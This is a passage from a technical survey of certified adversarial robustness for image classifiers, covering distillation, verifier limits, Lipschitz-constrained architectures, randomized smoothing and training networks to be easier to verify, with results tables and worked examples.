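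The attacked images are essential to this. A student that copied the teacher only on clean CIFAR-10 images, without an IBP loss, reached 30.72% accuracy under attack at 2/255, while the teacher reached 72.41%.

CC-Dist compares the activations just before the last layer instead of the class probabilities. It adds this comparison to CC-IBP, a method closely related to MTL-IBP. The table gives averages over six training runs. ImageNet64 consists of ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

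| Dataset and radius | Clean, CC-IBP | Clean, CC-Dist | Certified, CC-IBP | Certified, CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 81.59% | 63.51% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 55.18% | 34.89% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 43.86% | 26.45% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41% | 28.62% | 13.56% | 14.12% |

The 95% confidence intervals overlap only for certified accuracy at 8/255, so the other gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The student is far easier to verify than its teacher. At 2/255, the verifier certified 64.4% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images for one student and 1.2% for its teacher.

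It is less clear which kind of distillation is better. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* compares the two methods with the same teacher and settings. At 2/255, AD-CERT reached 65.20% certified accuracy and CC-Dist 59.80%. But the settings were chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist averaged 64.43% in its own study, so most of the difference seems to come from the teacher or the settings.

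### Verifier, training or network

A better verifier could raise certified accuracy without changing the networks. The annual verification competition compares verifiers on common problems, which in 2026 included a benchmark called "challenging certified training". In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) rank α,β-CROWN first overall, followed by Vibecheck and PyRAT. The scores are relative, so the best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points even if it leaves many cases undecided. Some benchmarks also leave out easy cases, such as TinyImageNet images that a simple bound-propagation method can certify.

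A perfect verifier could raise a network's certified accuracy only as far as its accuracy under attack, so the gap between the two is the most that better verification could gain. For AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gap is 0.85 points (35.84% certified and 36.69% under attack). At 2/255, it is 3.3 points for AD-CERT and 6.2 for CC-Dist. Running the verifier longer does little to close the gap. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 seconds per image to 100, the Pareto fronts stayed the same.

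A much stronger verifier would also allow networks to be trained with fewer constraints. In CTBench, the best adversarially trained CNN7 networks reached 72.42% accuracy under attack at 2/255 and 42.48% at 8/255, about seven points above the best certified results. The verifier certified none of the first ten images for these networks. Because attacks can miss adversarial examples, CNN7 loses at most about seven points by being easy to verify.

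At radius 8/255, the choice of network and training data probably matters more. In 2022, Li and colleagues reported over 65% accuracy under attack without restricting the architecture, more than 20 points above the best CNN7. Some of this gain carries over to certified accuracy. SortNet, which has a built-in Lipschitz bound, certifies 40.39%, while ReLU networks stop near 36%, so neither the dataset nor the difficulty of verification explains the ReLU networks' limit.

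### Does the data impose a ceiling?

In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) argue that overlap between classes limits certified accuracy for every network and training method. Their starting point is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve:

β = E[1 − maxₖ p(k | x)],

where p(k | x) is the probability that input x belongs to class k. The Bayes error is above zero if some inputs are ambiguous, such as a photograph of an animal from behind that could show a cat or a dog.

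Zhang and Sun model the robustness requirement by spreading each example evenly over its perturbation set, and prove that this never lowers the Bayes error. They then count every point within ε of a boundary between the most likely labels as an error, and add the Bayes error elsewhere. For CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, this caps certified accuracy at 67.49%. AD-CERT reaches 65.08%, which is 2.4 points lower, so if the cap is correct, little room for improvement remains at this radius.

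The cap depends on an estimate of how the images of each class are distributed. Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump around each known image and adds them up. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, far too few for a reliable estimate in 3,072 dimensions, one for each value in an image. Wide bumps can also make the estimated classes overlap more than the real ones do.

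Other researchers have objected that the classes in real datasets are well separated. Zhang and Sun reply that photography and compression lose information, and that human annotators disagreed about over a third of the CIFAR-10 images they relabelled. This is evidence of ambiguity, but it does not show how close images of different classes are.

Accuracy under attack also casts doubt on the cap, which applies to the true robust accuracy of any classifier. At 2/255, the teacher in the CC-Dist study reached 73.26% under strong attacks and the students averaged 70.62%. For the cap to hold, the attacks must have missed adversarial examples on about 6% of the test images for the teacher and 3% for the students. That is possible, but the cap falls as the radius grows, and some networks exceed 65% under attack even at 8/255.

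The formula can also fail when the distribution is known exactly. Suppose class A makes up 90% of the data and is distributed evenly between 0 and 1, class B makes up the other 10% and is distributed evenly between 1 and 2, and ε = 0.1. The formula gives a cap of about 95%, but a classifier that switches from A to B at 1.1 is robustly correct on all of class A and on every B input above 1.2, which together make up 98% of the data. The formula fails because it counts the spread-out copies as data, whereas robust accuracy is the share of original inputs that are safe.

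If two images with different labels are within 2ε of each other, their perturbation sets overlap, so no classifier can be robustly correct on both. Counting such pairs in a test set would give a simpler, valid cap on robust accuracy for that set, without any density estimate.

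## Architectures with a built-in Lipschitz bound

If a network's design limits its Lipschitz constant, its scores for an input determine a certified radius, so it needs no separate verifier. SortNet, mentioned in the previous section, is an example built for the ℓ∞ norm. Most such networks target the ℓ2 norm, and the largest now have two billion parameters.

### From margin to radius

Let F(x) be the vector of scores for input x, and suppose F has Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm:

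‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂ for all x and δ.

Suppose also that the top class leads the runner-up by a margin m. A perturbation changes the prediction only if it closes the gap between the top score and some rival. If the whole score vector moves by a distance s, the gap shrinks by at most √2·s, which happens when the top score falls by s/√2 and the rival's rises by s/√2. Since s is at most L‖δ‖₂, the prediction cannot change as long as

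‖δ‖₂ < m/(√2·L).

With L = 1 and m = 0.6, the certified radius is 0.42. The usual test radius, 36/255 or about 0.14, requires a margin of only 0.2. In the ℓ∞ norm, the top score and the competing score can each change by as much as L times the radius, so the certified radius is m/(2L).

A change of ℓ2 length 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by about 0.65 of a brightness step. An ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 allows every value to change by two steps, so accuracies at these two radii are not comparable.

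### Why layer norms fail for ordinary networks

The Lipschitz constant of an affine layer Wz + b is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. The constant of a ReLU layer is 1. Multiplying the constants of all layers gives a valid bound for the network, but usually a very loose one. Consider the matrices

W₁ = [[2, 0], [0, 1/2]] and W₂ = [[1/2, 0], [0, 2]].

W₁ and W₂ each have norm 2, so the product bound is 4. But W₂W₁ is the identity, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. Ten such pairs in a row give a bound of about a million, which makes the certified radius about a million times too small. The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most.

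An orthogonal matrix, which satisfies WᵀW = I, preserves the length of every vector. A stack of such matrices therefore has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, which equals its product bound.

Better estimates of the Lipschitz constant alone would not make an ordinary network certifiable, because its decision boundary actually lies close to the data. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24.

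### Layers that preserve length

Trockman and Kolter introduced orthogonal convolutions based on the Cayley transform in 2021. The transform turns any square matrix V into an orthogonal one:

A = V − Vᵀ and W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Because Aᵀ = −A, the factors cancel in WᵀW and leave the identity. For example, if A = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]], W is a rotation by 90 degrees. Ordinary gradient descent can change V freely while W stays orthogonal.

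A convolution applies the same small filter at every position of an image, but making the filter orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal. A Fourier transform solves this problem by splitting the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication for each spatial frequency. The layer applies the Cayley transform to each matrix and then converts the result back into an image.

The block reflector layer of Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, uses

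W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This matrix reverses the part of a vector that is in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged, so the vector's length stays the same. V has fewer columns than rows, which keeps the matrix to be inverted small. Two earlier methods, SOC and LOT, rely on iterative approximations, and Lai and colleagues point out that these can break the Lipschitz bound when they are too inaccurate.

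Other layers guarantee only that they never increase length. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, rescale the columns of a weight matrix so that its norm is at most 1, and training then brings it close to orthogonal. The SLL layer, from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), builds a similar rescaling D into a residual layer, which adds a correction to its own input:

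z = x − 2WD⁻¹ReLU(Wᵀx + b).

For a scalar input x, with W = D = 1 and b = 0, this is x − 2ReLU(x) = −|x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero.

A norm of at most 1 in each layer is enough for a sound certificate, but small singular values weaken the gradients during training. *LipSSD* (2026), which applies these methods to object detection, therefore keeps all the singular values of each layer close to 1.

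Lai and colleagues compared seven types of layer in the same architecture on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% for LOT to 78.3% for block reflectors. Adding four million synthetic images from a diffusion model to the training data made a larger difference, raising the block reflector network from 70.6% to 78.3%.

### Activations and losses

ReLU never increases distances, but it loses the differences between negative values by mapping them all to zero, which can make the product bound loose. For example, the function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has Lipschitz constant 1, but its two weight matrices each have norm √2, so the product bound is 2. Scaling both matrices down to norm 1 reduces the function to |x|/2.

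MaxMin avoids this loss by replacing each pair of values (a, b) with (max(a, b), min(a, b)). This only reorders the values, so the vector's length is unchanged. Residual layers such as SLL can keep ReLU, as the −|x| example shows. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that 1-Lipschitz residual ReLU networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output. It is not known whether this also holds for functions with several outputs, which most classifiers have.

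Training must also produce large margins, since a 1-Lipschitz network with tiny margins gives correct but useless certificates. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) notes that these networks generally have more trouble fitting the training data than generalising from it. Lai and colleagues therefore reduce the loss on examples that already have a large enough margin, so that training concentrates on the others. On a small CIFAR-10 network, this raised certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 29.2% to 32.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.9%.

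### Scaling to ImageNet

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained 1-Lipschitz networks with one and two billion parameters. Instead of computing an orthogonal matrix from free parameters at every step, they update the orthogonal matrix itself:

W ← W exp(Δ), where Δᵀ = −Δ.

The exponential of such a Δ is orthogonal, so the new W is too. Because the steps are small, a few terms of the exponential's series are usually enough to approximate it. A correction once per epoch removes the accumulated error.

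LipNeXt also does not use ordinary convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps around at the image's edges preserves length only if its filter has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

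Hu and colleagues collected the results in the table. Training for LiResNet, from *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), estimates the Lipschitz constant of each block of layers and penalises the product of these constants. The network is not built to be 1-Lipschitz. BRONet is the block reflector network.

| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Network | Parameters | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
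|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Cayley | 21 million | no | 74.6% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | SLL | 236 million | no | 73.3% | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% |
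| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LiResNet | 51 million | no | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 41.0% | 22.4% |

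Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two ImageNet radii, so no single LipNeXt network achieves both results. At radius 1, LipNeXt leads LiResNet by eight points but has about 40 times as many parameters. At 36/255, its lead over BRONet with synthetic images is only half a point.

In a test on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, quadrupling the width of a 32-layer network still raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, but doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers did not help. On CIFAR-10, the amount of data limited the benefit of size. Without synthetic images, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%.

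The certificate can be much weaker than the network's real robustness. Lai and colleagues attacked a smaller BRONet on CIFAR-10. At a perturbation radius of 36/255, its certified accuracy was 69.9% and its accuracy under attack was 76.1%, but at 108/255 they were 40.4% and 62.6%. Part of this gap may exist because the attacks missed some adversarial examples. However, the certificate also assumes that the margin shrinks at the fastest rate the Lipschitz bound allows, and around most inputs it may shrink more slowly.

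### Networks for ℓ∞ perturbations

For the ℓ∞ norm, an affine layer is 1-Lipschitz if the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to at most 1. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) showed that this constraint severely limits standard Lipschitz networks, which combine such layers with activations that act on one value at a time.

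Their theorem concerns functions of d true-or-false inputs that do not depend on the order of the inputs, such as logical OR. For OR, the point with all zeros is labelled 0, and the d points with a single 1 are labelled 1. Switching on input i raises the score of a single neuron with weights w by wᵢ. Since the absolute weights add up to at most 1, some wᵢ is at most 1/d. Even with the threshold halfway between the scores of the all-zeros point and the point with only that input on, the certified radius is at most 1/(2d).

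Zhang and colleagues proved that for every non-constant function of this kind, there is a dataset on which no standard Lipschitz network can certify a radius above 1/(2d), whatever its depth, width or activation. A 1-Lipschitz classifier based on the nearest data point achieves 1/2 on the same dataset. For an OR over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the limit would be about 0.0006, whereas benchmarks use radii of 0.1 and 0.3.

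The maximum of the inputs represents OR without this loss, because it rises from 0 to 1 when any input switches on. It is an order statistic, meaning the k-th largest of a set of values for some k. An ℓ∞-distance neuron can compute it:

y = ‖x − w‖∞ + b.

An ℓ∞-distance neuron outputs the largest absolute difference between an input value and its weight, plus a bias. If no input value changes by more than ε, the output changes by at most ε, so the neuron is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm for any weights. When the inputs are between 0 and 1, a neuron with zero weights and zero bias outputs the largest input. Two layers of these neurons can represent every Boolean function and, on a bounded region, every order statistic.

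MaxMin networks also compute maxima, but only two values at a time, and they need a depth proportional to d to represent every Boolean function of d inputs. On MNIST at radius 0.3, a shallow MaxMin network reached a certified accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 93.40% for SortNet.

SortNet generalises the distance neuron. Each of its neurons adds its own constants to the inputs, takes absolute values, sorts the results from largest to smallest, and returns a weighted sum. In the practical version, the k-th largest value has weight (1 − ρ)ρᵏ⁻¹, where 0 ≤ ρ < 1. When ρ = 0, only the largest value has nonzero weight, as in a distance neuron.

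Sorting would make training slow, so SortNet keeps each value with probability 1 − ρ, sets the others to zero, and takes the maximum. The k-th largest value is the maximum if it is kept and the k − 1 larger ones are set to zero, which has probability (1 − ρ)ρᵏ⁻¹. The average result therefore equals the weighted sum.

SortNet's advantage is limited to large perturbations. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it reaches a certified accuracy of 40.39%, compared with 40.06% for an earlier ℓ∞-distance network and 35.84% for AD-CERT, the best ReLU network in the earlier comparison. At 2/255, its best variant reaches 56.94%, which is lower than AD-CERT's 65.08%. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, SortNet reaches 18.18%, far below MTL-IBP's 30.67%.

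### Why self-attention resists a global bound

Transformers process an input as a sequence of vectors called tokens, which represent pieces of the input such as words or image patches. Self-attention replaces each token with a weighted average of all tokens, and the weights depend on products between tokens. Changing one token therefore changes both the values being averaged and their weights.

Take three tokens that are single numbers, x, s and −s, and set all weight matrices to 1. The new value of the first token is the average of the three numbers, weighted in proportion to exp(x²), exp(xs) and exp(−xs). Its slope at x = 0 is

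(1 + 2s²)/3,

which is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. No constant bounds the slope for every s. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs. On bounded inputs such as images the constant is finite, but it can be very large. Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, divides by the spread of a token's values and becomes arbitrarily sensitive as that spread approaches zero.

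Kim and colleagues proposed computing attention weights from squared distances between tokens instead of dot products. This makes attention Lipschitz, but the bound grows with the number of tokens. *CertViT* (2023) reports that simply forcing transformers to have a low Lipschitz constant leaves both clean and certified accuracy very low.

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) measured how much accuracy language models lose when their Lipschitz constant is bounded. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary baseline. Matching the baseline required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. The true constant may be far smaller, but a bound that large is too loose to give a useful robustness certificate.

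In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) redesigned attention as a gradient descent step on a convex function. In one dimension, such a step multiplies the distance between two nearby points by |1 − ηh|, where η is the step size and h is the function's curvature. If h lies between 0 and M, choosing η ≤ 2/M keeps this factor at or below 1. The resulting layer is 1-Lipschitz in the token it updates when the other tokens, its context, are held fixed. Furuya and colleagues also proved that these transformers can approximate any single-output function with matching Lipschitz bounds.

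However, an adversary who alters an image can change every patch at once. The output then also depends on the context, for which the proof guarantees only a finite constant that depends on the number of layers. LipNeXt and *LipShiFT* (2025) avoid this problem by replacing attention with shifts. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with a built-in Lipschitz bound that anyone had certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

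### Comparison with randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks are the leading methods for ℓ2 perturbations, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). Smoothing also depends on a Lipschitz bound, which comes from the added noise rather than the architecture. If p(x) is the probability that a classifier returns a given label under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz for any classifier. The difference between the values of Φ⁻¹(p(x)) for the top two labels is therefore 2/σ-Lipschitz, and dividing it by 2/σ gives the certified radius that Cohen and colleagues derived.

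On ImageNet, smoothing is much more accurate because it can use any existing classifier, including a transformer. A diffusion model first removes most of the noise, so the classifier needs no special training. The experiments in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) start from a classifier with 88.6% accuracy, whereas the largest LipNeXt reaches 57.0%. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, who introduced this use of diffusion models in 2022, reported 71% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, while LipNeXt certifies 41.2% at the much smaller radius of 0.14. The denoiser introduces errors of its own, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) improved certified accuracy by training the classifier to tolerate them.

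Smoothing takes more computation than a Lipschitz network, which needs one pass per image. Smoothing runs the network on thousands of noisy copies of each image, so most studies test at most 1,000 images.

A smoothing certificate holds only with high probability, and raising that probability takes more samples. A Lipschitz certificate has no sampling error, but it is only as reliable as the computed value of L. Power iteration, a common method, approaches a layer's norm from below, so stopping early underestimates L and overstates the radius. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed certifier that reported 98.42% certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 1.58, even though attacks found more adversarial examples within that radius than that accuracy allows.

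## Architectures suited to bound propagation

A network without a built-in Lipschitz bound needs a verifier that propagates bounds through its layers. The computation required depends less on the number of parameters than on the number of unstable ReLUs, whose inputs can be either positive or negative within the perturbation set. Sparse weights, moderate depth and suitable width can keep this number low or keep the bounds tight. Attention and some recurrent layers loosen bounds in other ways.

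### Why unstable neurons drive the cost

Each split on an unstable ReLU turns one problem into two, so k unstable ReLUs can lead to 2ᵏ cases. At one millisecond per case, verification can take up to about 17 minutes with 20 unstable ReLUs and 12 days with 30. Stable ReLUs add no cases, so Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs, all unstable.

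The search usually needs far fewer than 2ᵏ cases, partly because one split can stabilise other neurons. Suppose two ReLUs receive x and x − 0.5, with x in [−1, 1]. Both are unstable, but when x ≤ 0, x − 0.5 is negative and the second ReLU is inactive, so there are three cases instead of four. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes a verifier that exploits this effect without changing the network. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) explains that verifiers also recompute bounds after each split to slow the growth of the search.

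Unstable neurons also loosen the bounds of incomplete verifiers, since only they need a relaxation. The triangle relaxation overestimates a ReLU with inputs in [l, u] by up to −ul/(u − l), which is 0.5 on [−1, 1] and 5 on [−10, 10]. In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer et al. (2026) removed neurons that were always active from semidefinite relaxations. When enough neurons were stable, this cut computation time by more than 40% to 60%, depending on the relaxation. It also loosened the bounds, but less so in networks with more stable neurons.

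The number of unstable neurons is a property of the network and not of the function it computes. If v stays between 1 and 3, ReLU(v) is stable and equals v, but so does

2 + ReLU(v − 2) − ReLU(2 − v),

which contains two unstable ReLUs. The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark built on this principle. According to Ladner and colleagues, a tool called Relusplitter destabilises stable neurons to produce an equivalent network that is harder to verify.

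### Training for sparse weights and stable neurons

Xiao and colleagues showed that simple changes to training can make networks much easier to verify. They trained small MNIST networks against attacks at radius 0.1 and checked them with a complete verifier. After adversarial training alone, the verifier proved 19% of predictions robust, even with an hour per image. Adding an ℓ1 penalty on the weights raised this to 82.17% with only two minutes per image. Setting weights below 0.001 in magnitude to zero raised it to 89.13%, and then removing ReLUs that almost always stayed in one phase brought it to 91.58%. Clean accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 98.94%.

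Sparse weights leave fewer variables in the verifier's linear programs. They can also stabilise neurons. For example, a neuron with 100 incoming weights of size 0.1, each applied to an interval of half-width 0.1, has an interval of half-width 1. If its centre is 0.5, the interval is [−0.5, 1.5] and the neuron is unstable. With only 40 of these weights and the same centre, the interval is [0.1, 0.9] and the neuron is stable.

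Xiao and colleagues then added a penalty on instability itself. For a neuron with input bounds l and u, the penalty is

−tanh(1 + u·l).

The penalty is close to −1 for the interval [1, 3], 0 for [−1, 1] and close to 1 for [−3, 3]. The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which overestimates the number of unstable neurons but never misses one. The table compares networks trained with and without the penalty. Certified accuracy counts only proofs completed within 120 seconds.

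| Dataset and radius | Clean, without | Clean, with | Certified, without | Certified, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94% | 98.68% | 91.58% | 94.33% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40% | 98.10% | 86.45% | 89.79% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75% | 97.33% | 77.99% | 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64% | 61.12% | 45.53% | 45.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69% | 40.45% | 7.09% | 20.27% |

The penalty made verification 4 to 13 times faster on MNIST and 1.6 to 3.7 times faster on CIFAR-10. A stronger penalty left an MNIST network with 16% as many unstable neurons and made verification 65 times faster, but lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point. The large gain in verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 came entirely from easier verification, because accuracy under attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%.

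On MNIST at radius 0.3, the larger network had higher accuracy under attack than the smaller one (93.25% versus 92.05%) but lower certified accuracy (59.60% versus 80.68%). Modern certified training needs no separate penalty to stabilise neurons, since only 3.7% were unstable after SABR training.

### Pruning and replacing neurons

Pruning removes weights or neurons from a network, usually to save memory and computation. *HYDRA* (2020) chooses which connections to remove by their effect on a robust training loss, whereas earlier work removed the smallest weights. It was the first study to combine pruning with certified training, including CROWN-IBP, and also applied the method to randomized smoothing. *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that pruning generally improves certified robustness under branch and bound because it tightens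 bounds and reduces the need to split. A pruning method designed to reduce instability worked better than general-purpose ones.

Linearity grafting replaces selected ReLUs with trainable linear functions γv + ω. Pruning a neuron is the special case γ = ω = 0. The original 2022 method chose unimportant neurons that were often unstable. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, instead choose the unstable neurons that most loosen the next layer's bounds, measured by the width of the neuron's interval times the size of its outgoing weight. They replace about 15% of the neurons in most layers, then fine-tune the network with adversarial training. They report higher certified robustness even without certified training.

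Their theoretical explanation is weaker. They state that replacing unstable ReLUs with linear functions of slope at most 1 cannot increase the network's local Lipschitz constant. But ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, and replacing both ReLUs with the identity gives 2x, which doubles the constant. The claim is more plausible for bounds computed layer by layer, which ignore such cancellation.

A certificate for the original network does not cover a pruned or rounded copy, because the copy has different weights. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) therefore averages the clean and certified losses over the full network and several compressed versions during training. Rounding weights to multiples of q changes each by at most q/2, so the method also trains against harmful weight changes within a small range. It achieved better clean and certified accuracy than existing methods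 in most tested conditions.

### Width and depth

Adding depth loosens interval bounds much faster than adding width, at least before training. In the linear networks that Mao and colleagues analysed, the propagation tightness τ of random weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the width, but exponentially with depth.

Narrow layers cause a different problem. Suppose the data lie in a randomly oriented 100-dimensional subspace of a much larger input space. A linear network can compress each input to 100 values and reconstruct it perfectly. But IBP widens the interval of each reconstructed value about 64-fold on average, and even the smallest box that contains all the reconstructions is about eight times as wide as the input box. A layer as wide as the input can copy it without widening any interval.

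Mao and colleagues tested both effects by training CIFAR-10 networks with IBP at radius 2/255. Among networks with 3 to 13 layers, certified accuracy on the training set peaked at seven layers. Widening a seven-layer network from half to 16 times the standard width kept raising certified training accuracy, with diminishing gains. On test images, doubling the width of a SABR network raised certified accuracy only from 62.84% to 63.28% at 2/255 and from 34.12% to 34.95% at 8/255. Doubling the width of an IBP network lowered it from 34.17% to 33.98% at 8/255.

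Results from 2026 show that width can also make proofs harder. The verification competition's benchmark on certified training uses standard and wide versions of CNN7, trained with MTL-IBP. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN checked each network on 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
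| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The standard network's 66.04% at 2/255 is about a percentage point higher than AD-CERT's result. The wide network might be just as robust as the standard one, since it would reach 74.61% if every undecided image were robust, compared with 72.62% for the standard network. At 8/255 few images were undecided, so verification time does not explain the wide network's lower result there.

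### Transformers

In transformers, self-attention adds to the difficulty caused by unstable ReLUs. It computes scores by multiplying quantities from pairs of tokens. These quantities depend on the same input, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent. For example, if x lies in [−1, 1], then x·x lies in [0, 1], but multiplying the two intervals gives [−1, 1].

A softmax then turns the scores into weights. With two scores a and b, the first weight is

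eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ).

If softmax attention is applied to two tokens with scores a and b in [−1, 1], the first token's weight, eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ), lies between 0.12 and 0.88. Bounding the numerator and denominator separately gives a range from 0.07 to 3.69, because eᵃ appears in both but is treated as if it could take a different value in each. Rewriting the weight as 1/(1 + eᵇ⁻ᵃ) removes this error, but interval arithmetic introduces another when the layer averages the tokens' values. If both values are exactly 1, the average is 1 because the weights add up to 1, but interval arithmetic bounds each weight separately and returns [0.24, 1.76].

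Layer normalization is harder still to bound, because it divides by a standard deviation, and the result has no finite bound if the interval for that standard deviation contains zero. Implementations add a small constant, which makes the bound finite but very large. Batch normalization avoids this problem because it uses means and standard deviations stored during training, so it is an affine layer when a verifier checks the finished network.

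Linear relaxations preserve some of the dependence between quantities, and α,β-CROWN can also split the ranges of smooth functions. But an exponential remains curved on every piece, so splitting reduces the relaxation error without removing it, whereas one split makes a ReLU exactly linear on each piece.

The vision transformers in the 2026 competition are correspondingly small, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and use batch normalization instead of layer normalization. One has two layers, divides each CIFAR-10 image into four patches and reaches 59.78% clean accuracy. The other has three layers, uses 16 patches and reaches 62.21%. Both mainly use adversarial training, and the three-layer model adds an IBP loss with a weight of 0.01. The benchmark tests them at radius 1/255, which is half the smaller of the two usual CIFAR-10 radii, and allows 100 seconds per image. It excludes images that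 can be successfully attacked or that a simple bound-propagation method can already verify, so the share of solved cases is not a certified accuracy.

### Large networks with small perturbation sets

The same competition includes VGG-16, an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, about 2,000 times as many as the transformers. It consists of convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling. The 18 properties to verify cover changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image.

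A small perturbation makes such a large network manageable because it leaves most neurons in the early layers unchanged. VGG-16's first layer applies 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, so one pixel affects at most 9 × 64 = 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. The others have fixed values and cannot be unstable. The affected area grows with depth, but far fewer neurons become unstable than when every pixel can change. A proof for one pixel does not establish robustness to changes across the image, so the benchmark does not show that verifiers can handle ordinary robustness properties at this scale.

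Networks with few inputs are also easier to verify, because a verifier can split the input ranges instead of the neurons. One benchmark has networks with up to 68 million parameters, some of which include vision transformers, but only five inputs.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) offers verification by sampling for networks that exact analysis cannot handle. The computation it needs does not depend on the number of unstable neurons, but its guarantees are only probabilistic.

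### Recurrent layers over unbounded context

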